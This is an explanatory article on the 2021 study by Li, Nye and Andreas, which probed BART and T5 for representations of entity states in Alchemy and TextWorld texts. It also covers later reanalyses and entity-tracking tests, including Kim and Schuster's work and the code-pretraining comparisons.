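# Implicit Representations of Meaning in Language Models: the 2021 Study by Li, Nye and Andreas

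## The question the study asked and how it defined meaning

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas of MIT, studies language models, which are programs trained to predict text. It reports that two such models, BART and T5, encode the changing state of the things a text describes, even though they were trained only on text. The paper appeared in August 2021 at ACL-IJCNLP, a large conference on language processing, and became early evidence in the debate over whether language models contain world models. A world model is an internal representation of the entities in a domain and how they change. Researchers disagree about how complete and stable it must be, and whether it must causally affect the model's output.

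The paper opens with a choice between two accounts of why language models work as well as they do. On one account they have very good statistics about which words occur together, and that is all. On the other they also represent the world that the words describe. Li, Nye and Andreas looked for evidence of the second. (Both accounts can be true at once, as Li noted in her 2023 thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*.)

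### Bender and Koller's argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, regardless of its design or how much text it gets.

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, namely the speaker's communicative intent. In symbols, meaning is a set of pairs $M \subseteq E \times I$, where each pair $(e, i)$ joins an expression to an intent that it can be used to evoke, and understanding is the process of getting from $e$ to $i$. They also recognize conventional meaning, which stays constant across an expression's uses. They don't specify what it is, but they require some way to interpret it, such as testing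 it for truth against a model of the world.

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system whose only training task is to predict strings. Its training data therefore contain many examples of $e$ but none of $i$. They argue that data showing only one side of a relation do not give a learner enough information to recover the relation, and that the system therefore cannot learn meaning.

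They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus, which has never connected the word "coconut" with anything, replies with a phrase B often used ("Cool idea, great job!"). A may well accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't send anything useful.

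Bender and Koller's second example, about programming, is closer to what the 2021 study tested. They imagine training a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They consider this clearly unfair because, they argue, the code alone does not contain the information about what running it does.

Bender and Koller also considered the reply that a network's internal vectors might themselves be meanings. They rejected it, partly because such vectors lack interpretations. Belinda Li and colleagues present their 2021 paper as an "empirical response" to arguments of this kind. They try to supply an interpretation by mapping a model's vectors to claims that are true or false of the world the text describes. Whether such a mapping would satisfy Bender and Koller is a separate question.

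### The two models

Facebook's BART and Google's T5 split a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("beaker" becomes "be" and "aker"). An encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a decoder uses the vectors to write new text one token at a time. The vectors depend on context, so "chest" can have one vector in a text where the chest is full and another in a text where someone has emptied it.

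The study used BART-base, which has 139 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and T5-base, which has 220 million. Both are tiny by present standards. Their makers had pretrained them on large general collections of text. BART's included web pages, books, news and stories, and T5's was a big web collection called C4. The MIT group then fine-tuned the models, which means giving them a shorter round of training on one narrow kind of text. The group used either instructions for handling beakers or transcripts of games, and trained the models to produce whatever came next.

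The encoders in BART and T5 process a text in both directions, so the vector for a word in the first sentence can reflect an event in the last. This makes it reasonable to look for the current state of a chest at the place where the text first mentions the chest. Andreas (2024), in the talk *Language Models as World Models*, stressed that in modern models that work strictly from left to right, the vector for an early word cannot contain anything about what happens later.

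### Situations and information states

Deciding whether a model encodes the state of a described world requires a definition of that state. Belinda Li and colleagues took theirs from dynamic semantics, a family of theories in linguistics and philosophy that Hans Kamp, Irene Heim, and Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed from the early 1980s on. In these theories, a sentence's meaning is the change it makes to what a listener knows, an idea summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) by the slogan "meaning is context change potential".

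Take a fixed stock of entities, properties and relations. A proposition is a single claim about one or two of the entities, such as locked(door) or contains(chest, key). A situation is a complete specification, one that makes every proposition either true or false. An information state $I$ is the set of all situations compatible with everything the text has said so far. A proposition $\phi$ then has one of three values in $I$:

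- true, if it holds in every situation in the set;
- false, if it holds in none of them;
- undetermined, if it holds in some and fails in others.

In the encyclopedia's example, three independent propositions $p$, $q$ and $r$ allow eight situations. To a listener who knows nothing, all eight are possible. Learning that $p$ is false rules out four of them, and learning that either $q$ is true or $r$ is false rules out one more, which leaves three.

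The paper's own example is a chest with a key in it. Before the text begins, every proposition is undetermined. Two sentences then change the values like this:

| Proposition | After "The only thing in the chest is an old key" | After "You pick up the key" |
|---|---|---|
| contains(chest, key) | true | false |
| contains(chest, apple) | false | false |
| empty(chest) | false | true |
| possesses(you, key) | false | true |
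| eaten(apple) | undetermined | undetermined |

The first sentence implies that there is no apple in the chest, though it doesn't mention apples. The second implies that the chest is now empty, though it doesn't mention the chest. A coherent story can go on with the player using the key, but not with the player taking an apple out of the chest. To write coherent continuations, a model has to avoid such contradictions somehow, and Li, Nye and Andreas hypothesized that it does so by representing the information state.

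A sentence that reports an action has to replace each situation with the one the action leads to. Ruling situations out, as in the $p$, $q$, $r$ case, would not produce the table's last column, because it cannot turn contains(chest, key) from true to false. A proposition that holds in every situation in a set also holds in every situation in any smaller set drawn from it. Belinda Li and colleagues allow for both kinds of update.

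In Heim's version of the theory, a listener is like someone who keeps a file card for each thing under discussion and writes new facts on the right card. Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* traces this analogy to a 1976 paper by Karttunen. Andreas used it in his slides on the 2021 paper, which present language models as file cards. In this analogy, the vectors at an entity's mentions are its card.

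### Probing, and why it needs a comparison

A person can't tell from several hundred numbers that a chest is empty, so researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a chosen fact from a model's vectors without changing the model. In the notation of Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the model turns a text $x$ into vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and the probe $g$ maps those vectors to a property $z$. Here $z$ is the value of a proposition. If the probe does well on texts it did not see in training, researchers usually conclude that the vectors carry the information.

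That conclusion can be badly wrong, because the probe learns too. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags, which a probe can do only by memorizing which word goes with which tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe, which can only weight and add up the numbers in a vector, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did about equally well on the real parts of speech, but the linear probe's score is much stronger evidence about ELMo because that probe was less able to memorize.

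Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the check on whether a probe's accuracy means anything. Researchers can make a similar check by running the same probe on a network with random weights or by comparing the probe with a rule that uses no network. Belinkov points out that probes on random networks often do surprisingly well.

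Li, Nye and Andreas used linear probes, reasoning that such a simple classifier could not work out the consequences of a story by itself and could only read off what the encoder had already computed. They also tried untrained networks and set a no-change baseline, which ignores all actions and answers that each entity is still in its initial state. This baseline is often right in texts where many things stay the same.

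Comparisons of this sort cannot show whether the model uses the information, because a probe can find a property in the vectors that has no effect on the model's output. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the vectors and observes the model's output.

### Alchemy and TextWorld

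The experiments needed texts that come with a record of the true state after each step. The authors used two sources.

Alchemy is a set of human-written instructions for draining, pouring or mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. The MIT group took it from the existing SCONE dataset, using 3,657 examples for training and holding back 245 development examples for evaluation. They began each example with a statement, in a fixed format, of how many units of which colour each beaker contained. If the third beaker starts with four units of blue and the instruction is to drain two, the proposition that it has two units of blue becomes true. Since the initial state is fully specified and every action has a definite result, the information state always contains exactly one situation.

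The models were fine-tuned on initial states and instructions but not on the resulting states, which were used only as labels for the probe. This resembles the Java example. But the instructions do provide indirect evidence of the resulting states. Andreas explained that they never include anything impossible or pointless, such as emptying an empty beaker or pouring into one that would overflow, so a model that tracked the contents would predict the next instruction better.

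TextWorld is a program that generates text adventure games, in which a player walks through rooms, opens things and picks things up. Li, Nye and Andreas sampled 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine other worlds for evaluation. Three automated players produced the transcripts, one playing perfectly and two partly at random. The room layout stays the same from game to game, but the objects' locations change. In these games some facts are undetermined, because a player who has not yet entered the kitchen does not know what is in it.

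In TextWorld, it was awkward to decide which facts count as undetermined. The game engine lists everything that is true in the world, including facts the player has had no chance to discover. A strict rule that the player knows only about things seen or handled would ignore regularities that an experienced player learns over many games. Li, Nye and Andreas instead trained another copy of BART to predict the true and false propositions from a transcript, and marked a proposition as unknown when the model's confidence was too low. This is sensible, but it departs from the formal definition. In the TextWorld results, unlike the Alchemy results, "unknown" means that a neural network much like the ones under study had low confidence in its prediction.

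### The three claims

Belinda Li and colleagues concluded that a linear probe can decode the information state from the vectors at the mentions of entities. They found that this encoding comes mainly from pretraining on general text and less from fine-tuning on text about beakers or games. They also moved vectors from one encoded text into another and found that the encoding influences what the models write next.

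Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that the representations are approximate and full of errors, and that they match only the simplest parts of Kamp's theory, which are a set of entities and a list of facts about each one that new sentences can revise. Linguists built much of dynamic semantics to handle hard cases such as the words "every" and "some", which play no real part in either dataset. The researchers describe what they found as "structured, queryable and manipulable", and call it meaning "in this narrow sense". Their definition relates a text to the situations it describes. It leaves out the speaker's communicative intent, on which Bender and Koller based their definition of meaning.

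## What the probes recovered, and the reanalysis of those results

### How the probe works

The probe takes one proposition at a time, compares its vector with a vector from the text, and outputs a truth value.

To get a vector for a proposition, Li and colleagues wrote it out as a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 green", ran the sentence through the same encoder they were probing, and averaged the vectors of its tokens. To get a vector from the text, they used a "localizer", a rule that picks out the tokens about the relevant entity and averages their vectors. In Alchemy, the localizer picks the beaker's description from the opening statement. This description always has eight tokens ("the", "third", "be", "aker", "has", "4", "green" and a comma). In TextWorld, the localizer picks every mention of the entity. For a relation such as contains(chest, key), it averages over the mentions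 of both entities.

Training then fits a map between the two vectors while the encoder stays fixed. For Alchemy, let $m_b$ be the average vector for beaker $b$'s description, and let $e_{b,v,c}$ be the vector for the sentence that gives beaker $b$ a volume $v$ of colour $c$. The probe's answer is

$$(\hat v, \hat c) = \arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{b,v,c} \cdot (W m_b + a)$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ are the only things the probe learns. In words, the probe transforms the beaker's vector and takes its dot product with the vector of each candidate sentence, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. It marks the candidate with the highest score as true and the rest as false.

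Suppose the third beaker starts with four units of green and someone drains two. The encoder reads the whole text, including the instruction, and the localizer averages the eight vectors at "the third beaker has 4 green,". To illustrate with made-up vectors of only two numbers, let the transformed vector $W m_3 + a$ be (2, 1). If the candidate "the third beaker has 4 green" has the vector (0, 3), it scores 3, while "the third beaker has 2 green", with (2, 1), scores 5 and "the third beaker is empty", with (1, −1), scores 1. The probe selects "2 green", which is right, even though the words at that place in the text are "4 green". The real list of candidates is much longer. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) reused the setup in *Baked-in State Probing* and counted 210 possible states for each beaker.

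In TextWorld, several propositions about one entity can be true at once and others can be undetermined, so the probe classifies each proposition $\phi$ separately. The probe is bilinear, meaning linear in each of its two inputs, $e_\phi$ and $m_\phi$. It computes the score $e_\phi^\top W_k m_\phi + a_k$ for each value $k$ (true, false or undetermined) and predicts the value with the highest score.

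The probe was much more accurate when the propositions were written as sentences. Li and colleagues also tried describing each beaker's state with a hand-built list of numbers, which a small network learned to turn into a vector. With BART, this reduced the share of beakers the probe got right from 75.0% to 45.7%, well below the score of a rule that ignores the instructions. They concluded that the information is laid out linearly relative to the encoder's own sentence vectors, but not relative to features that a person would choose.

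Matching words between the sentences and the propositions can't account for everything the probe gets right. In Alchemy, word matching gives the right answer only when a beaker has not changed, and the no-change baseline already accounts for those cases. In TextWorld, "You close the chest" makes closed(chest) true and open(chest) false, but it shares a verb only with closed(chest), and about half of all actions share no words with any proposition.

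### Accuracy and baselines

Li and colleagues used two measures. Entity accuracy, which they call Entity EM, is the share of entities (or pairs of entities) for which the probe gets every proposition right. Full-state accuracy, or State EM, is the share of texts for which it gets every proposition about every entity right. All figures in the table below are percentages, with BART's before T5's in cells that have two. For networks without pretraining, the researchers reported only the best result among the configurations they tried.

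| What the answer comes from | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, full states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, full states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned model | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned model, no pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
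| No-change baseline | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent state of each entity | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

In Alchemy, the probe's per-beaker accuracy is 12 to 13 points higher than that of a baseline that assumes the beakers never change. Nearly all of that gain comes from pretraining on general text. The probe reaches 74.1% on a pretrained T5 with no training on beaker instructions, but only 62.8% on a network trained solely on those instructions, which is no better than the baseline. Fine-tuning matters more for recovering the full state, where it raises accuracy on T5 from 4.3% to 14.3%.

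The full-state figures for Alchemy look more impressive than they are. Nearly every text contains an instruction that changes something, so a rule that ignores instructions is bound to score about 0%. T5's 14.3% is also roughly what one would get if the probe judged each beaker separately and made its errors independently, since

$$0.755^7 \approx 0.14.$$

The figure is therefore no evidence that T5 represents the seven beakers together as one consistent state. BART's figure is 7.6%, lower than the 13.3% that the same calculation gives. The BART probe's errors are spread more evenly over the texts than they would be by chance, as one would expect if the probe regularly misses the beaker that has just changed.

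In TextWorld, the best simple baseline guesses each entity's most frequent state. It gets 81.8% of entities right without using any text, more than the probe does on a network with random weights. But it almost never gets a full state right, while the probe on T5 does so more than half the time.

### Reading from the wrong entity

Li and colleagues also tested which tokens encode information about a beaker's state. For Alchemy, they trained separate probes on single tokens, taken either from the description of the beaker in question or from the description of another beaker. Probes on tokens from the beaker's own description were the most accurate, and the colour word gave the best result. Probes on tokens from other beakers' descriptions were barely more accurate than the 32.4% baseline.

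This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most beakers never change. A probe that could read only a beaker's initial contents would also do well at the right description and badly everywhere else. Andreas reported 64% accuracy from the word "has" in the right description, about the same as the no-change baseline.

For TextWorld, the researchers paired each entity at random with another one in the same text and had the probe predict its state from the other's mentions. For example, the probe had to judge whether the chest was open from the mentions of the old key. Entity accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5 and from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because this test used only texts that mention both entities.) Li and colleagues described the information as roughly local to an entity's mentions, to a degree that depends on the data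 and the model, but this overstates the locality in TextWorld, where another entity's mentions worked almost as well.

They compare these tests to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, who kept the vectors but randomized the labels, whereas Li and colleagues kept the real labels and swapped the vectors. In both designs, a probe that still scores well must be relying on something other than the information under study. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks with random labels because they can be trivial and unlike natural language, so that memorization is the best strategy. Swapping the vectors avoids this problem because the labels are real states of the world. The Alchemy probe is selective by this test, but the TextWorld probe hardly is.

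The wrong entity could plausibly work so well in TextWorld for two reasons. The encoder reads in both directions, so it could spread facts about the chest over the whole text, including the mentions of the key. Or the probe might not need the text much, because it always receives the proposition's own vector. If a proposition is true in nearly every game, the probe can learn to predict "true" whenever it is given that vector.

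Other TextWorld results suggest that the vectors do carry some information about the story. With T5, the probe scored 97.6% when it read only the last mention of an entity and 95.9% when it read only the first. It could also recover a relation between two entities from just one of them. With T5, it got all of a text's relations right 55.5% of the time when it read the entities one at a time and 54.4% when it averaged them, compared with 21.9% for random weights.

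### Kim and Schuster's reanalysis

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalyzed these results, using model outputs that Belinda Li had given them, to find out which beakers the Alchemy probe was getting right.

The 2021 study probed all seven beakers after every instruction, but an instruction affects at most two, so 62.7% of the beakers probed were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and were now empty. Kim and Schuster count these as trivial too, because an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to show that the beaker is empty, whatever it held before. Only the remaining 12.4%, in which a beaker's contents changed but did not disappear, require combining the initial state with the later instructions.

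On the trivial cases the probe was right 86.8% of the time, and on the others 3.1%. These figures fit the published accuracy of about 75% to 76%:

$$0.876 \times 0.868 + 0.124 \times 0.031 \approx 0.760 + 0.004 = 0.764.$$

More than 99% of the probe's correct answers therefore came from trivial cases. Someone who knew which beakers had ended up empty, and copied the initial state for the rest, would score 87.6%, about 12 points more than the probe.

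Li and colleagues had reported a similar pattern for BART in their appendix. The probe's error rate was 13.3% for beakers that had not changed and 44.6% for those that had. It rose from 11.3% of beakers after one action to 33.4% after four, and averaged 25%. (Li and colleagues also give the average as 2.7 beakers out of seven, which must be a slip, as 25% of seven is 1.75.) Every wrong answer was either that the beaker was in its initial state (36.8% of errors) or that it was empty (63.2%). The reanalysis shows that almost all the correct answers were also one of these two, so the probe was in effect detecting whether a beaker had ended up empty.

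The result still has some value, because the vectors at "the third beaker has 4 green" have to reflect an instruction that comes later. "Trivial" also understates some of the cases. The Alchemy instructions do not always identify a beaker by its number. One of them is "throw out the orange beaker", which requires the reader to find the orange beaker. Pouring one beaker into another also empties the first, even though the instruction contains no word like "drain". But detecting that a beaker is empty falls far short of encoding an information state.

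The pattern also fits a remark Andreas made while taking questions during his 2024 talk. He raised the possibility that the probe recovers only what is written in the text about each object. "I think that is actually probably true", he said, and he described the vectors as holding the latest text about an object and its implications.

The reanalysis of TextWorld weakens the original findings less. Kim and Schuster point out that many propositions are true in every game, in both the training and the evaluation data, such as that the chest drawer is in the bedroom. Guessing the most common answer in the training data, without looking at the story, scored 88.5%, compared with 96.9% for the probe on T5. Li and colleagues reported only 81.8% for a similar baseline, and Kim and Schuster do not explain the difference. If the 88.5% and 96.9% figures are comparable, the probe still makes only about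 a quarter as many errors as guessing.

Two error rates in the original appendix do not fit a probe that only memorized the fixed facts. The probe's highest error rate, 11.8%, was on compass relations, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom, although the room layout is the same in every game. Its error rate was 0.039% on whether something is open, which players can change.

Skewed labels of this kind are a common problem in probing. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by also reporting accuracy for only the objects that a text mentions.

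### Arithmetic, colour mixing and a stronger decoder

A score of 3.1% on the hard Alchemy cases does not necessarily mean that the models lost track of the beakers. In an example from Kim and Schuster, the first beaker holds one unit of green and the third holds three of red. Someone pours the third into the first and mixes. The first beaker now holds four units of brown. To get this right, a model must add one and three and know that red and green make brown. If its vectors recorded the pouring but not the resulting sum or colour, the probe would get no credit, because entity accuracy is all or nothing. Kim and Schuster acknowledge these extra demands and say it is unclear whether the poor result comes from the setup or from a real lack of ability.

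The linear probe may also have missed information in the encoder's vectors. Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder, a full network rather than a single matrix, to write out the final state from those vectors. It got 53.5% of full Alchemy states right, against 7.55% for the linear probe and 0% for a decoder working from random weights. If its errors were independent, it got about 91% of beakers right, more than the 87.6% that the trivial cases alone would give, so it probably solved a fair number of the hard cases. Li and colleagues took its success as a sign that the encoder stores some of the state nonlinearly.

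However, a network this strong could have computed the state itself. Hewitt and Liang noted that if vectors preserve all of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. This was the original reason for using a linear probe.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained BART on the same data to write out the current state as well as the next instruction, using the correct states as labels. It got 57.8% of full states and 92.2% of beakers right. The full-state score is close to the decoder's 53.5%, though the comparison isn't exact because their training could change the encoder too. But it shows that BART can reach such a score with the help of labels, whatever information about states it encoded beforehand.

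The 0% from random weights is also inconclusive. An untrained encoder may scramble the text too badly for a decoder to learn much from it. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 on a simpler task about objects in boxes, the pretrained version learned it almost perfectly, while a randomly initialized version predicted "empty" nearly every time. Pretraining can make state tracking much easier to learn from labelled examples, even if the pretrained model was not already doing it.

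*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) calls this possibility the syntactic record hypothesis, under which the model stores the text and its structure, and the probe learns to derive the meaning. To test it, the paper describes keeping the programs and the model's vectors but changing what the commands mean, then training a new probe to predict the new states from the old vectors. In Alchemy, for example, "drain" could be redefined to mean filling a beaker. If the vectors hold only a record of the text, the new probe should do as well as the original one, whereas a drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had computed something specific to the real meanings. Li and colleagues did not run such a test, so the decoder's 53.5% could have come from an encoder that computed the states or from one that only kept a good record of the instructions.

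## Whether the models use the recovered state

Belinkov stressed in his review that a probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model does not use to produce its output. Tang and colleagues found a clear case in CodeLlama 13B, a language model that Meta trained heavily on program code. They gave it texts about objects in numbered boxes, with sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Probes could detect the removal in the vectors at both "jar" and "2". When the researchers erased this information only at "jar", the model went back to listing the jar among the box's contents. When they erased it only at "2", the model still left the jar out, which showed that its answer did not depend on the information there.

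### Moving one beaker's vectors into another text

To test directly whether the models use the recovered state, Li and colleagues changed the vectors and observed what the models wrote next. They used a synthetic version of Alchemy, in which a program writes the instructions from fixed templates, so that they could check automatically whether a new instruction made sense. They also fine-tuned the models on synthetic text.

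The experiment starts with two texts that give the same initial contents for every beaker. One text ends with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and the other with an instruction to empty the second. The encoder processes text in both directions, so the description of the second beaker gets different vectors in the two texts, even though their opening words are identical.

Li and colleagues took the encoding of the first text and replaced the vectors at the second beaker's description with those from the second text. No real text produces this mixture. If the vectors at a description reflect the beaker's current state, the mixture represents both beakers as empty, and the decoder should write instructions that leave both alone. The table gives the percentage of each model's instructions that were acceptable continuations, with BART's figure before T5's.

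| Vectors given to the decoder | Acceptable after both texts | Acceptable after the first text | Acceptable after the second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| Second text | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Mixture | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

The swap raised the share of instructions that fit both texts by about 37 points for each model. If the swap succeeded completely, each model's instructions would fit each fact in the mixture as often as they do in an ordinary text. Assuming independent errors, BART would then score $0.962 \times 0.877 \approx 84\%$ and T5 would score $0.930 \times 0.872 \approx 81\%$. T5's actual score is fairly close to this estimate, while BART's is well below it.

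Only 21.6% of BART's instructions after the first text were also acceptable after the second. The rest presumably used the second beaker, which is a surprisingly large share for one beaker among several, and the paper does not explain it. Because so few instructions were acceptable after both texts, the swap could have changed the output considerably.

Unlike a probe, the experiment shows that the vectors at a beaker's description affect what the decoder writes, and in the predicted direction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a review of the philosophical debate, calls the result "tentative evidence" that a model can form an approximate representation of entities' states from text. Li and colleagues were also cautious, writing that the experiment relates states to behaviour only in a very general way and leaves open whether a model's bad instructions come from errors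 in its representation of the state. They suggested one possible link but did not test it. The probe's mistakes leaned towards "empty", so the decoder might unnecessarily avoid beakers that still have liquid in them.

Kim and Schuster object that the transplanted beaker had always just been drained completely in the text. The word "drain" might change the vectors for the beaker's description in a way that makes the decoder avoid that beaker, without the vectors recording how much liquid is left. They therefore call for repeating the experiment with operations that do not reveal the final state.

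A partial drain would be the simplest such operation. Suppose the second beaker starts with four units and the second text drains two. After the swap, the decoder should generate instructions to drain the remaining two units but not three or four. If the vectors recorded only that the word "drain" had appeared, the decoder would either avoid the beaker or ignore the change in volume. Pouring would be a harder test. If the second text pours three units into a beaker that holds one, the transplanted vectors should let the decoder drain four units, even if neither text mentions that amount.

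BART and T5 might not pass, since the probe was right on only 3.1% of the comparable cases in human-written Alchemy. But the synthetic text was easier. The probe on BART got 88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of full states right in the synthetic text, well above its scores on the human-written text.

### Choosing an instruction that can be carried out

A model that uses the state of the beakers should assign higher probability to instructions that someone could carry out. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, Toshniwal (2022) tested this on BART after fine-tuning it on the human-written Alchemy instructions. For each of 100 artificial examples, BART assigned a probability to 100 candidate next instructions, some possible and some impossible, and Toshniwal checked whether the most probable candidate was possible.

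The candidate BART chose was possible in 48% of the examples. Picking a candidate at random would succeed in 45.56%, plus or minus 4.65 points, so BART did no better than chance. Toshniwal and colleagues published the same experiment in *Baked-in State Probing* in December 2022. They concluded that BART most likely had not learned to use the state when predicting the next sentence, even if it had learned to represent it.

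They ran the same test on BART models trained with the correct states as labels. The top-ranked instruction was possible in 70% of the examples for the model that had learned to write either the state or the next instruction, and in 74% for one that sometimes had to write the state first and then the instruction. (With only 100 examples, the difference between the two means little.)

The extra training barely improved the model's predictions of ordinary Alchemy text. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, fell from 2.98 to 2.91. A model can evidently predict these instructions almost as well without checking whether they are possible, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning did not teach BART to check.

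The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with the intervention experiment, in which an unmodified BART wrote an acceptable instruction 96.2% of the time after the first text and 87.7% of the time after the second. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned and tested BART on the same kind of synthetic text, whereas Toshniwal fine-tuned it on human-written instructions and tested it on artificial ones. The unfamiliar wording may have hurt BART's score in Toshniwal's test, but it can't fully explain the result, because the models trained with explicit states faced the same change and did much better.

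The tasks also differed. In the intervention the models generated instructions, while in Toshniwal's test BART ranked sentences it was given. Length and phrasing affect a sentence's probability, so they could outweigh a weak preference for instructions that can be carried out.

Perhaps most importantly, the intervention only tested whether the models took account of one or two beakers being emptied. Toshniwal's test covered every reason an instruction might be impossible, such as draining three units from a beaker that holds two. A model that tracked only which beakers were empty could do very well in the intervention and still choose many impossible instructions in Toshniwal's test. This explanation also fits the reanalysis of the probe, which found that nearly all the probe's correct answers concerned beakers that were empty or unchanged. Such a model should do slightly better than chance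 on Toshniwal's test, since it could rule out some candidates, but with 100 examples the standard error is about five points, so a small advantage would be easy to miss.

### Asking what is in a box

Kim and Schuster took a more direct approach by asking language models to state what had happened to the objects in a text. This avoids training a probe, and a model that answers correctly must have used the relevant information somehow.

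Each of Kim and Schuster's texts lists the contents of seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each, and then describes up to twelve operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". If Box 1 starts with a peach, and someone adds a watch and moves an apple there from Box 0, the model must name all three objects and nothing else. Kim and Schuster asked about every box after every operation, and reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box.

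They designed the task to block the shortcuts they had found in Alchemy and TextWorld:

- Typical locations are no help, because a program places everyday objects in numbered boxes at random.
- No operation empties a whole box, so no single word plays the part of "drain". The task also requires no arithmetic or colour mixing.
- In one version, the worked examples and the test questions share almost no words. The examples might be about moving a car between boxes, and the test about taking a furby out of "Container A".
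- No arrangement of object counts across the seven boxes appears in both the examples and the test, so a model can't fill new names into a pattern it has already seen.

Li, Nye and Andreas used as a baseline informed guessing, which chooses up to three objects at random from those the text has mentioned together with the box.

OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the initial contents. So did two sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions. Their accuracy was near zero on boxes whose contents had changed. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 tracked changes and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. It also did better than guessing when the operations were harder to interpret, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5", but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations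 grew.

Kim and Schuster's fine-tuned T5, which learned the task almost perfectly, did only slightly worse when tested on new objects. After training on texts with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of answers right on longer sequences. It did much worse when the test used different wording, and no better than guessing when the test combined different wording with longer sequences. Its performance therefore depended partly on the form of its training examples.

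### The effect of training on code

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of program code, and the GPT-3 models mainly on ordinary text. Human feedback could not explain the difference in performance, because one GPT-3.5 model trained without it outperformed GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches a model to track state because writing correct code requires tracking each variable's current value. But OpenAI had disclosed little about these models, so they could have differed in other ways.

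Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. They used pairs of openly available models in which one was the other with additional training on code. Code Llama clearly outperformed Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, as did DeepSeek-Coder over DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, got 64.9% of answers right on boxes that at least one operation had affected.

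Additional training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. This might mean that code in particular helps, rather than structured text in general, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also be due to dataset size, since most of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

### Newer tests

The boxes task also has a shortcut. Each text contains only one of each object, so a model can treat a removed object as gone from every box and still answer correctly, even if it ignores which box the object came from. Tang and colleagues found evidence inside the models that they do roughly this, and wrote new test cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

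In one case, two boxes each contain a pill and someone removes the pill from one of them. When asked about the other box, CodeLlama 13B wrongly left out its pill 56% of the time, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so 27% of the time. In another case, the text says to remove a hat from a box that never contained it. CodeLlama then failed to list the hat in the box that did contain it 84% of the time, and Llama 49%. This case is less telling, since a human reader might also assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes. When someone took an object out of one box and later put it into another, CodeLlama left it out 62% of the time and Llama only 1%.

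Results look much better on simple stories. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, compared models with 48 people on short texts about someone tidying a room. One of their tests, which resembles Toshniwal's, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a continuation in which the character picks up an object from its current location than to one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. People chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Pythia models scored 53.5%, barely above chance, at 70 million parameters, reached the human level at 410 million, and scored 89.6% at 12 billion. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect.

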